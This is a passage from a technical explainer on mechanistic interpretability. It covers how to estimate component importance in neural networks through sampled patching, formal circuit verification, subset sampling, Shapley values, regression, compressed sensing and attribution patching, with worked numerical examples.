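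A complete ranking is rarely necessary. A researcher looking for the ten most important heads can test all 144 on 100 pairs, drop those that are clearly too weak, and test the 20 strongest on another 900. This takes 14,400 + 18,000 = 32,400 patched runs, compared with 144,000 for testing every head on all 1,000 pairs. The first round could drop an important head whose effect happens to be small in those 100 pairs, so the cut-off should leave a margin of a few standard errors.

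Choosing the highest scores also exaggerates them. Suppose 100 components have no average effect, and their scores have independent sampling errors with a standard error of 0.02. The highest score will be about 0.05 on average. Causal importance is defined using an absolute value, which adds a similar bias to each component's score even without selection. A component whose true average effect is zero will have an estimated importance of about 0.016 on average. Measuring the selected components again on new pairs removes the exaggeration from selection, but not the bias from the absolute value.

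### Inputs that the sample misses

Now consider a head whose output affects the logit difference on one prompt pair in 1,000. Patching it there changes the difference by 5, and everywhere else the effect is zero. A random sample of 1,000 pairs misses every one of the relevant pairs with probability

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

If a head matters on one pair in a thousand, the researcher needs to sample about 3,000 pairs for a 95% chance of including at least one where it matters. If the head mattered on one pair in a million, the researcher would need about three million pairs, and patching each of the 144 heads on every pair would take 432 million runs.

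The usual error estimate is also misleading in this case. The head's true average effect is 0.005, with a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the true standard error for 1,000 pairs is 0.005, as large as the effect itself. But the researcher doesn't know the true standard deviation and has to estimate it from the sample. If the sample misses the relevant pairs, all 1,000 measured effects are zero, so the estimated standard error is also zero and the result looks perfectly precise. When all m sampled pairs show zero effect, it is safer to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the head matters on at most about 3/m of all pairs, which is 0.3% here.

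Whether such a miss is a problem depends on what the score is for. An average effect of 0.005 is small, so a researcher who wants to explain typical behaviour can ignore the head with little loss. The miss is serious for someone who wants to know whether the head could ever change the model's answer. Rare but large effects do occur in real models, as Engmann and colleagues found when they removed experts from OLMoE's last layer.

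Sampling can be far more efficient when the researcher knows what the rare inputs look like. If the head responds only to sentences with a repeated surname, the researcher can take 500 pairs with that feature and 500 without it, then weight the two averages by 0.001 and 0.999. This is a simple form of importance sampling, which draws more heavily from inputs where the event is likely and then corrects for the oversampling. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, applied the idea to transformers to estimate how often a model would choose a specific, very unlikely token as its top prediction. Importance sampling outperformed both ordinary sampling and a method that extrapolates from the distribution of activations. The researcher still needs a way to find the inputs that matter, and can miss a rare type that the search never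 reaches.

### Guarantees for inputs that nobody ran

Sampling can put an upper bound on how often a circuit fails, but it can't establish that the circuit never fails on an untested input. That requires a proof covering every input in a specified range. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) obtains such proofs for circuits in image classifiers using neural network verification, a set of techniques for proving that a network's output stays within given limits over a range of inputs.

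Their first guarantee concerns the circuit's input. Let f_G be the full model and f_C the circuit, with every component outside the circuit fixed at constant values α. The circuit is input-robust over a region Z if

‖f_C(z | outside = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

The left-hand side measures the difference between the outputs, and δ is the largest difference the researcher will tolerate. Z consists of small neighbourhoods around a set of images, so it contains every version of those images in which the pixel values change by no more than a fixed amount. Z therefore contains infinitely many inputs, and no average or probability is involved.

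To prove the condition, Hadad and colleagues join the full model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. They then use a verifier to check whether any input in Z makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. The verifier works out a range for each value in the first layer, uses those ranges to bound the values in the next layer, and continues to the output, without running individual images.

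One calculation can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose a model outputs ReLU(x) + 0.1 × ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the circuit keeps the first neuron but sets the second to zero. For any x between 0 and 2, x − 1 is between −1 and 1, so the second neuron's activation is between 0 and 1. The circuit's output therefore differs from the model's by at most 0.1 over the whole range.

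In larger networks, ranges computed separately for each neuron quickly become too wide. For example, if two neurons both compute ReLU(x) and the output subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but treating their ranges separately for x between 0 and 2 gives a result between −2 and 2. Verifiers reduce this problem by tracking how neurons depend on the same inputs and by splitting the region into smaller cases. The number of cases can double with each ReLU neuron that could be either on or off, because each one adds a possible split. A verifier that stops early with ranges that are too wide may fail to certify a robust circuit, but it won't certify a circuit that isn't robust.

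The second guarantee concerns the values that replace the components outside the circuit. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit to stay within δ of the model for every set of replacement activations the model could produce on an input in a continuous region. The verifier takes two inputs. The circuit runs on one of the original images, while the full model runs on any image in the region and supplies the activations for everything outside the circuit. This resembles patching from every reference image in the region at once.

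#### Finding a circuit that passes

To find a circuit, the main algorithm starts with the whole network and considers each component in turn, removing it only if the verifier can still certify the remaining circuit. A network with 100 components needs 100 verification queries. A binary search needs about seven, but guarantees only that the resulting circuit contains at least one component that can't be removed. Repeating the full search until no more components can be removed takes up to about 10,000 queries and guarantees that every remaining component is necessary.

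Even that circuit may be larger than it needs to be. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which the output is the exclusive-or of several bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. A circuit containing x₂ and two copies of x₁ always outputs x₂, because the copies cancel. Removing one copy of x₁ breaks the circuit, but it still works if both are removed and only x₂ remains. They prove that one pass of the main algorithm avoids this problem if it certifies both guarantees together and two further conditions hold. The range of replacement inputs must include the range of circuit inputs, and the model must be able to produce from a single input any combination of activations taken from different inputs. The last condition is hard to meet because all the activations in an ordinary run depend on the same image.

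They tested the method on networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images for taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). A component was a neuron in the MNIST network and a convolutional filter in the others. For each task, they searched for 100 circuits in two ways. One search checked the difference in logits on sampled inputs, and the other used the verifier to prove a limit over the whole neighbourhood. Both searches set the components outside the circuit to zero.

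| Task | Time with sampling (s) | Robust circuits with sampling | Circuit size with sampling | Time with verification (s) | Circuit size with verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 2,971 | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 0.31 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 612 | 15.8 |
| GTSRB | 0.11 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 991 | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 180 | 6.8 |

All the verified circuits were robust because the search accepted a removal only if the circuit still passed the test. Most sampled circuits failed somewhere in the neighbourhood, but adding between one and three components on average was enough to avoid this. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation met the second guarantee, while verified circuits of about the same size always did. Those searches took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit.

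The comparison somewhat favors verification. A circuit fails if its error exceeds the tolerance at a single point, even if it matches the model almost everywhere else. Verification also had thousands of times as much computing time. A sampling method that spent 50 minutes searching for slightly altered images on which the circuit failed might have narrowed the gap, but it couldn't have proved that no such images remained.

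The guarantee covers only neighbourhoods around the chosen images, and those images are still a sample. Small continuous changes are also harder to interpret for language models, because a slightly altered token vector usually doesn't correspond to any text.

#### How large a model can be

Hadad and colleagues used standard networks from an annual verification competition and acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also describes verification and proof-based methods as limited to small models. As an example of a proof-based method, it cites Gross and colleagues, who used an explanation of how a model works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

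*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reaches the scale of GPT-2, but only after changing the model. After failing to find a verifiable circuit in the trained model, the researchers removed its normalisation steps and replaced selected attention heads with short programs. They then verified, on a specified set of 1,280 prompts, a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks. That set is small enough to run in full, so covering it doesn't require a solver. The solver is useful for questions that no finite number of runs can settle, such as whether the circuit's decision would stay the same under every small change to the values at a chosen point inside the model.

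### Estimating an average without samples

Verification bounds the worst case, which may be far from the average. ARC is trying to estimate averages from a network's weights, without running sampled inputs through it. ARC's 2025 essay *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain with an event that happens only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the event has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly three million samples, whereas observing the event itself would take about 10¹⁸.

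*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a working method for a much simpler case than a language model. It applies to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks made only of feed-forward layers, with random, untrained weights and normally distributed inputs. The method has four steps.

1. Describe the inputs by their means and covariances, which are known exactly.
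2. Use the weights of the first layer to calculate the means and covariances of the weighted sums that its neurons receive.
3. Estimate how the activation function changes them. For example, if a neuron receives a normally distributed sum with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average activation after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling 1,000 inputs would give the same number with a standard error of 0.018.
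4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer. The mean at the output is the estimate.

After the first layer, the activations are no longer normally distributed, so the method can also track higher-order statistics, called cumulants, that describe the deviation. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

For networks of fixed depth and sufficient width n, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they also tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the same amount of arithmetic, the algorithm's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic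 operations, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling.

The advantage was larger for rare outputs. Ordinary sampling with N samples is worse than guessing zero for any probability below 1/N. The new method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples.

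The same approach could, in principle, estimate a component's importance. Setting a neuron to zero produces another network, and the neuron's average effect is the difference between the two networks' expected outputs. Wu and colleagues didn't test this, and small effects would be difficult to estimate. When a researcher runs both networks on the same sampled inputs, much of the sampling error cancels, but the errors might not cancel when the researcher calculates each network's expected output separately.

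Trained networks are the main obstacle. Training can make particular high-order relationships between neurons important, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. When ARC opened a contest in June 2026 to improve its estimates for random networks with eight hidden layers, it described the problem for trained networks as challenging even for tiny models. Real inputs are another difficulty, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of prompts that people write. That same month, a researcher at ARC suggested fitting a distribution to a sample of real inputs and then calculating the network's average output over it. In the simple case he describes, the squared error still falls in proportion to 1/T for T sampled inputs, as with ordinary sampling, but it is smaller for the same T.

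## How can many components be tested in one run?

Patching many components in one run avoids a separate run for each, but working out how much each contributed requires an assumption about how their effects combine. The simplest assumption is additivity, which means that patching a set of components changes the output measure by roughly the sum of the changes from patching each one alone.

### Random sets on random prompt pairs

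Subset sampling, as Kramár and colleagues describe it, uses an inclusion probability p, such as 0.01, and a number of runs m.

1. Draw a prompt pair x at random from the input distribution.
2. Include each component in a set η with probability p, independently of the others.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt with every component in η patched from the reference prompt. Record the change in the output measure, I(η; x).
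4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are m runs, with a new pair and a new set each time.
5. For each component n, take the average change over the runs that patched n and subtract the average change over the runs that didn't.

If m₊ runs patched n and m₋ runs didn't, the estimate is

Î(n) = (1/m₊) Σ I(η; x) over runs with n in η − (1/m₋) Σ I(η; x) over runs with n not in η.

A program needs to store only a count and a running total for each component in each group, not the individual runs. Each run on a new pair takes three forward passes, one on each prompt and one with the patches.

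In a small example with three components, patching A alone has an effect of 1.0, patching B alone has an effect of 0.4, and patching C alone has no effect. With p = 0.5, all eight possible sets are equally likely.

| Patched set | Change if effects add | Change if A and B interact by −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| A, C | 1.0 | 1.0 |
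| B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A, B, C | 1.4 | 1.1 |

If effects add, the four sets that contain A change the output by 1.2 on average and the other four by 0.2, so the estimate for A is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. The same eight runs give 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for B and 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 for C. B is in half the sets with A and half the sets without A, so its effect cancels out of the estimate for A.

In the last column, the effect of patching A and B together is 0.3 less than the sum of their separate effects. The sets with A now average 1.05, and the estimate for A falls to 0.85.

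### How interactions bias the estimate

Kramár and colleagues derive the size of this bias for a model in which components interact only in pairs:

I(η) = Σ I(n) over components in η + Σ σ(n, n′) over pairs in η.

Here σ(n, n′) is the interaction effect of n and n′, and all quantities are averages over the input distribution. Now compare the two groups of runs. Let R stand for the expected contribution of all the components other than n, including their interactions with each other. R is the same in both groups, because the draw that decides whether n is in the set has no influence on the other draws. A run that patches n also has the effect of n itself, plus its interaction with each other component that happens to be in the set, which has probability p. So

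average with n = I(n) + p Σ σ(n, n′) + R,

average without n = R,

expected estimate = I(n) + p Σ σ(n, n′).

If the components don't interact, the last sum is zero and the estimate is unbiased. With a true effect of 1.0 and interactions that add up to −0.3, the expected estimate is 0.97 at p = 0.1 and 0.85 at p = 0.5.

The bias depends on the sum of n's interactions with all other components, which can be large in a big model even when each interaction is tiny. If 1,000 components each interact with n by −0.003, the sum is −3. The expected estimate is then 0.7 at p = 0.1 and −0.5 at p = 0.5, where it has the wrong sign. Interactions among three or more components add further terms in p², p³ and so on.

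The estimate measures the effect of patching n when a share p of the other components already has reference activations. The patching effect defined earlier is the case where p is close to zero. A larger p can be more informative, for example when another component can take over n's function, because patching n alone would then show little change.

### Choosing the inclusion probability

A very small p keeps the bias low, but few runs then include any particular component. If effects add, and if the effect of n varies from pair to pair independently of the other components' effects, the error from random sampling is approximately

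m × (standard error)² = V/p + S + W × p/(1 − p).

V is the variance of n's effect across pairs. Only about mp runs patch n, so this variation averages out slowly when p is small. S is the sum of the other components' mean squared effects, and it measures the noise from choosing at random which of them to patch. This term doesn't depend on p because a larger p adds noise to each run but also balances the two groups better, and the two changes cancel exactly. W is the variance of the other components' total effect across pairs, and it matters more when each run patches more of them.

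Suppose V = 0.04, S = 2.5 and W = 0.5, with the true effect still 1.0 and the interactions still −0.3. The results below are for 1,000 runs. The total error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error.

| p | Runs that patch the component | Average estimate | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.997 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.97 | 0.054 | 0.062 |
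| 0.5 | 500 | 0.85 | 0.055 | 0.160 |

Here p = 0.1 is the best of the three values. But with 100,000 runs, the total error is 0.009 at p = 0.01 and 0.030 at p = 0.1, because extra runs reduce the sampling error but not the bias. A smaller p is therefore better when the budget allows more runs.

Kramár and colleagues chose between 0.01 and 0.03, after noticing early on that larger values consistently did worse. Even 0.01 patches many components at once when the components are small. In GPT-2 small, it would patch about 370 of the 36,864 neurons in every run.

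As with ordinary averaging, the error of subset sampling doesn't depend on the size of the distribution. Its advantage over exhaustive patching is that every run can use a new prompt pair. In a model with 1,000 components, exhaustive patching needs 1,000 patched runs to measure the effects on a single pair. Those measurements are exact, but with V = 0.04 the effect on one pair typically differs from the average by 0.2, over three times the total error of subset sampling at p = 0.1. If the researcher cares about only one pair, exhaustive patching is better because it has no error after 1,000 patched runs, while subset sampling still has a standard error of 0.05 from the other components.

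### Fixed blocks and hierarchies

Kramár and colleagues' Blocks method is another way to test many components together. It assigns components to blocks at random and patches each block as a whole, then goes through the blocks in order of effect size and patches their members one at a time. This resembles pooled blood testing, in which a laboratory mixes samples and retests individuals only if the mixture is positive.

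Suppose one of 10,000 components has an effect. With blocks of 100, the method needs 100 runs to test the blocks and at most 100 more to test the members of the strongest block. Larger blocks mean fewer runs in the first stage and more in the second.

The Hierarchical method groups small blocks into larger ones, so a search can discard large blocks early. If each block splits into B smaller ones, finding a single important component among N takes about B × log N / log B runs. The number of runs is smallest when B is e (about 2.72), so Kramár and colleagues split every block into three. For 10,000 components, the search takes 27 runs, three at each of nine levels.

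In real models, many components have some effect, so both searches need more runs than this. Effects can also cancel. If a block contains only effects of 0.5 and −0.5, its total effect is zero and the search reaches it last. Subset sampling avoids such fixed pairings because the two components are usually in different sets.

Both searches require many runs when effects are averaged over a distribution, because a block's average effect determines whether the search continues inside it. With 100 blocks and the 120 prompt pairs of the six-name task, this takes 12,000 runs before the search tests any component alone. A researcher could average over a sample of pairs, but would still have to run that sample for every block. Subset sampling uses the same collection of runs to estimate the effects of all components.

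Kramár and colleagues suggest Blocks for a single prompt pair and subset sampling for a distribution of pairs. These suggestions apply to coarse components such as whole layers, where gradient estimates may be inaccurate and patching every component takes too much compute. Attribution patching outperformed all these methods in their tests on neurons and attention heads.

### A limit on what a ranking has missed

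Patching each component on a shortlist of the top-ranked ones shows which of them a fast estimate overrated, but the estimate might also have ranked an important component too low to make the shortlist (a false negative). Kramár and colleagues use subset sampling to put an upper limit on the effect of any component outside the shortlist.

For each remaining component, the runs give a mean change with the component patched, ī₊, and a mean change without, ī₋. They also give the standard deviations s₊ and s₋. The test asks whether these results are compatible with a true average effect of size θ or more, using the statistic

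t = (θ − |ī₊ − ī₋|) / √(s₊²/m₊ + s₋²/m₋).

This is Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different sizes and variances. That is useful here because p = 0.01 gives 99 times as many runs without the component as with it. A large t means that an effect as large as θ would rarely produce such a small difference.

The procedure calculates a p-value for each component not on the shortlist and takes the largest. It then finds the lowest θ at which that p-value is still below, say, 1%. This θ is a 99% upper limit on the effect of every component left off the shortlist.

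The procedure doesn't need a Bonferroni correction. If some missed component really has an effect of θ or more, the procedure goes wrong only if that component's p-value falls below 1%, which happens at most 1% of the time. The other components can only raise the largest p-value, so they can't make this error more likely.

With many runs, the limit is approximately the largest value of (|ī₊ − ī₋| + 2.33 standard errors) among the remaining components. If the component with the largest value has a measured difference of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, the limit is about 0.043. The limit tends to be conservative when there are many components. Among 100,000 components with no effect and independent errors of this size, the largest difference would be about 0.045 by chance, so the limit would be about 0.068.

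The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that subset sampling is roughly unbiased, which requires that interactions between components don't cancel a component's effect. At p = 0.01, interactions would have to add up to −50 to cancel an effect of 0.5, which is implausible for a few heads but harder to rule out for a few hundred thousand neurons. The second is that the changes in each group are roughly normally distributed. A component with a very large effect on very few prompt pairs would skew the distribution and make the limit too low. Kramár and colleagues found that the second assumption tended to hold in their data, and they suggest a bootstrap, which resamples the recorded runs, as a safer option that takes more computation.

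They compared the limit with the true effects of components outside the top 1,024 of their improved attribution patching. On a single prompt pair, where the ranking had missed a fairly large effect, the test revealed it reasonably early in the runs. On a distribution, which had no large effect to find, the limit kept falling as they added runs. The distribution test also took much less computation than patching the 1,024 shortlisted components on every pair. These comparisons show that the limit behaves sensibly, but checking that a 99% limit holds 99% of the time would take many more comparisons.

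### Removing components in a random order

Subset sampling has to fix a share of components to patch. The Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a reward among the members of a team, averages over all possible shares. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to the filters of image classifiers. They remove filters from the network in a random order, replacing each filter's output with its mean, and credit each filter with the resulting drop in accuracy. A filter's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders:

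φ(n) = E[V(S with n) − V(S)],

where V is accuracy and S is the set of filters still in place after the removal of n.

When components interact only in pairs, the Shapley value of n equals the subset estimate at p = 0.5. In a random order, each other component comes before n half the time, so the Shapley value includes half of each interaction. For example, if n has an effect of 1.0 and its interactions total −0.3, both values are 0.85. They can differ if three or more components interact jointly.

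Ghorbani and Zou chose the Shapley value because it's the only way to divide the network's total performance among its filters that meets three conditions. A filter that never changes performance gets zero, interchangeable filters get equal values, and when performance measures are added together, a filter's value for the total is the sum of its values for each measure. The third condition holds even when the effects of filters don't add up, and it makes a filter's value for a set of images the average of its values for each image. Ghorbani and Zou could therefore evaluate each altered network on a random batch of 128 images instead of all 25,000.

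The Inception-v3 classifier has 17,216 filters, so working through even one order would take over 17,000 evaluations. Ghorbani and Zou used two shortcuts.

- They stopped each order once accuracy fell below a threshold and gave the remaining filters no credit. Removing about 10% of filters at random was enough to break the model, so this saved more than 90% of the evaluations.
- They stopped sampling a filter once its confidence interval lay clearly above or below the 100th-largest value. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network, this needed only 8.7% as many samples as plain averaging and gave almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.988.

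Because of the first shortcut, the scores come almost entirely from networks with at least 90% of their filters intact. This makes the scores more like subset estimates with a small p than the theory suggests.

The calculation still took 21 hours on 100 machines. Ghorbani and Zou report about 45 million forward passes, although 3,000 orders with at most about 1,500 removals each come to 4.5 million evaluations. At 128 images per evaluation, that is 576 million images, about a third more than would be needed to remove each filter individually and test on all 25,000 images. The Shapley value therefore takes no less computation than exhaustive ablation here, but it accounts for interactions.

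Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a gradient-based score, about twice as many had to be removed to reduce the model to guessing. For individual classes such as "zebra", removing sets of filters chosen by Shapley value also did more damage than removing sets chosen by testing filters one at a time.

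These tests favor scores that predict the effect of removing many filters together, which the Shapley value takes into account, unlike a single ablation. They are good evidence for using Shapley values to choose a set of filters to delete, but they don't show that Shapley values better estimate the effect of patching one component in an otherwise normal model.

### Regression on random ablations

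The difference between two averages treats every other component in the set as noise. Regression instead estimates all the effects together, so it can subtract the part that the other components explain. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024), the researchers ablate a random set of components, record the output for one example, and repeat this with tens of thousands of sets. They then fit the formula

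output ≈ b + Σ w(n) over the components left in place,

choosing the constant b and the scores w(n) to minimise the squared error. The output is usually the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, and ablation sets a component's weights to zero.

Shah and colleagues checked the scores by ablating new random sets of components of the same size and comparing the outputs with the formula's predictions. In the table, a component is a convolutional filter in the two image classifiers, a vector of weights in GPT-2 and a block of ten such vectors in Phi-2.

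| Model and data | Components | Runs per example | Share ablated | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | 2,306 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet images | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 | 200,000 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 100,000 | 2.5% | 0.66 |

The square of a correlation is the share of variance that a linear prediction explains, so adding up the components' scores explains about 72% of the variance in GPT-2's output but only 42% in ResNet-50's. Interactions between components probably account for much of the rest, although some of it must be error in the scores, since 100,000 runs aren't many for fitting 22,720 scores.

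On ResNet-50, adding up the effects of ablating each filter alone gave a correlation of only 0.34. The regression had an advantage in this comparison, because Shah and colleagues fitted and tested it on sets of the same size. Its scores describe a component's effect when 5% of components are ablated, while single ablations measure the effect in an intact network. The bias formula predicts that these effects differ. Shah and colleagues also found that scores fitted with 5% of components ablated made better predictions for small sets, while scores fitted with 10% ablated made better predictions for large ones.

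Every row of the table has more runs than components, so for a single example, ablating each component once would have taken fewer runs. On ResNet-50, regression still outperformed single ablations with a fifth of the runs, but that is still 20,000 runs for 22,720 filters. The number of runs also grows with the number of examples, because each example has its own regression. Scoring 1,000 stories in GPT-2 took 200 million ablated forward passes. Subset sampling avoids this by using a new prompt pair in each run, but it estimates only a component's average effect, not how its role differs between examples.

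Separate scores for each example can help find components that matter mainly for one class. Shah and colleagues looked for filters whose scores on ten pictures of chain-link fences differed most from their scores on 50 other pictures. Ablating eight filters found this way, out of 22,720, reduced accuracy on that class from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

### When only a few components matter

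An ordinary regression can't determine 1,000 scores from 100 runs, because many different sets of scores would fit equally well. But if nearly all the scores are zero, methods from compressed sensing, a field of signal processing, can find the few that aren't. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these methods to find attention heads that a language model needs for a skill.

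They zero random sets of heads and measure the model's accuracy each time on a fixed sample of questions, such as 100 mathematics problems. A method called the lasso then chooses a baseline β₀ and a score x_j for each head to minimise

(1/2M) × Σ (measured accuracy − predicted accuracy)² + λ × Σ |x_j|,

where M is the number of evaluations and the predicted accuracy is β₀ plus the scores of the ablated heads. The second term penalises every score that isn't zero, so a head keeps one only if it improves the fit enough to justify the penalty. The heads with the most negative scores are the ones whose removal hurts most. Results were more stable when each head was ablated in about the same number of runs instead of leaving this to chance.

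If k of N heads matter, theory suggests that the number of evaluations has to grow in proportion to k × log(N/k). This is about 27 for five heads out of 1,024 and about 38 for five out of 10,240. The theory doesn't give the constant of proportionality, but it implies that testing ten times as many heads takes only about 1.4 times as many evaluations.

Bair and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of greedy search with up to 50 times fewer evaluations. Greedy search removes each head in turn, keeps the most damaging removal, and repeats the sweep to choose the next head. A single sweep also worked in their tests and takes only a fraction of the evaluations greedy search needs, so the saving depends partly on the baseline. Each evaluation requires the model to answer every question in the sample, which takes far more compute than a single forward pass.

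In Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, zeroing as few as five of the selected heads reduced performance on the target skill by up to 60%, with little effect on unrelated tests. This confirms that the selected heads matter, but it is weaker evidence about the heads that the lasso left out. The skill must depend on some of those too, because keeping the selected heads and removing most of the others gave poor results.

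The lasso still assumes that effects add. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with gradient-boosted trees, sequences of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. A tree can split the runs by whether head A was ablated and then split each group by whether head B was, so its prediction can depend on the combination. This avoids listing every possible interaction in advance, which for 1,024 heads would include 523,776 pairs.

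In most of their experiments, Butler and colleagues masked words or image patches instead of model components. As they added runs, the lasso's predictions stopped improving, while the trees' predictions kept getting better. We would expect this if interactions, rather than sampling noise, had become the lasso's main source of error. In two tasks, they also observed that when a group of inputs had a strong interaction, the smaller groups within it usually had strong effects too, which helps the trees find the interaction. A pair of inputs that matters only in combination would be much harder for the trees to find.

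They also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used the trees to find interactions within and between layers, and by taking these into account when choosing heads, they could remove more heads than with the lasso. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in the deeper layers.

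## How accurate are gradient estimates of patching effects?

Attribution patching scores every component on a prompt pair without patching any of them. It computes the gradient of the output measure with respect to each activation and assumes that this gradient stays constant all the way to the reference activation. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* as a fast way to choose which components to actually patch.

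### From a patch to a slope

Let F(a) be the output measure on the clean prompt when a researcher sets one component's activation to a and everything after it recomputes. The patching effect is F(a_ref) − F(a_clean). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces F with its tangent at the clean activation:

F(a_ref) ≈ F(a_clean) + (a_ref − a_clean) · g,

where g is the gradient of F at a_clean. Subtracting F(a_clean) from both sides gives the estimate

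Î = (a_ref − a_clean) · g.

Suppose a head's output has two coordinates, with values (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 3) on the reference prompt, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.1). The change is (−1, 2), so the estimate is −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7. If the actual effect of patching is −0.6, the estimate is off by 0.1.

The largest term the expansion leaves out is usually half the curvature of F times the square of the change. Halving the change therefore cuts the error to about a quarter but only halves the effect. The estimate is most accurate when an activation differs little between the two prompts, or when the rest of the model responds to it almost linearly.

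The method needs three passes for each prompt pair.

1. Run the model forward on the reference prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it forward on the clean prompt and save every activation.
3. Run a backward pass from the output measure on the clean prompt. This applies the chain rule one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, and produces the gradient for every activation on the way.

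Computing each component's score then takes one multiplication and a sum. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so a pair of prompts takes the equivalent of about four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as many. Nanda calls this comparison somewhat unfair, because a researcher could first patch each head at all positions at once, then patch only the important heads position by position. His version takes the gradient on the reference prompt, so it estimates the effect of denoising. The formula here follows Kramár and colleagues, who take the gradient on the clean prompt and estimate the effect of noising.

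The number of passes still grows in proportion to the number of prompt pairs, but each pair adds only those four passes, however many components the model has. For 1,000 pairs in GPT-2 small, the estimates take about 4,000 passes, compared with 146,000 for patching every head and 37 million for patching every neuron. With 146,000 passes, all the effects could be estimated on 36,500 pairs.

Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over pairs. If a component has effects of 0.5 and −0.5 on two pairs, its causal importance as defined earlier is zero, but its score here is 0.5. They take absolute values because effects often cancelled across pairs in their data, and estimation errors could then make an important component look negligible.

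Attribution patching also works for connections. The score for a connection from component u to component v is the change in u's output times the gradient at v's input. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, pruned a model's connections using these scores. On average across their tasks, this recovered circuits better than earlier methods that relied on real patches. Attribution patching avoids more computation in newer models, which have more connections. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts over 79,000 in Gemma-2-2B and over 1.5 million in Llama-3.1-8B. With that many connections, multiplying the changes by the gradients is no longer a negligible part of the computation. Kramár and colleagues calculate that on Pythia-2.8B these multiplications already take more arithmetic than computing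 the changes and gradients.

### Saturated attention

The softmax that turns a head's raw attention scores into weights is flat at one end and steep at the other, so a straight line approximates it poorly.

Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, "Mary" and the start-of-text marker. The weight on "Mary" is w = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the raw score of "Mary" minus that of the marker. The head adds 4w to the logit difference. On the clean prompt s is 8, so the weight is 0.9997. Patching the key at "Mary", the vector that determines how strongly other positions attend to it, lowers s to 0. The weight drops to 0.5, and the patching effect is −2.0.

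At s = 8 the slope of the curve is w(1 − w) = 0.000335, so attribution patching predicts that the weight will change by −8 × 0.000335 = −0.0027 and the logit difference by −0.011. This is less than 1% of the true effect, so an important key becomes a false negative. Attribution patching overestimates the effect of the opposite patch, which restores the clean key. The slope at s = 0 is 0.25, so the estimated effect is 4 × 8 × 0.25 = 8, four times the true value of 2.0.

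Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives in Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters. Most were keys or queries (the vectors that determine where a position attends), and patching them greatly changed at least one attention weight.

To fix this, they calculate the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after it. For each patched key or query, they compute the new attention weights and multiply the change in each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. In the example, this gives (0.5 − 0.9997) × 4 = −2.0, which is correct.

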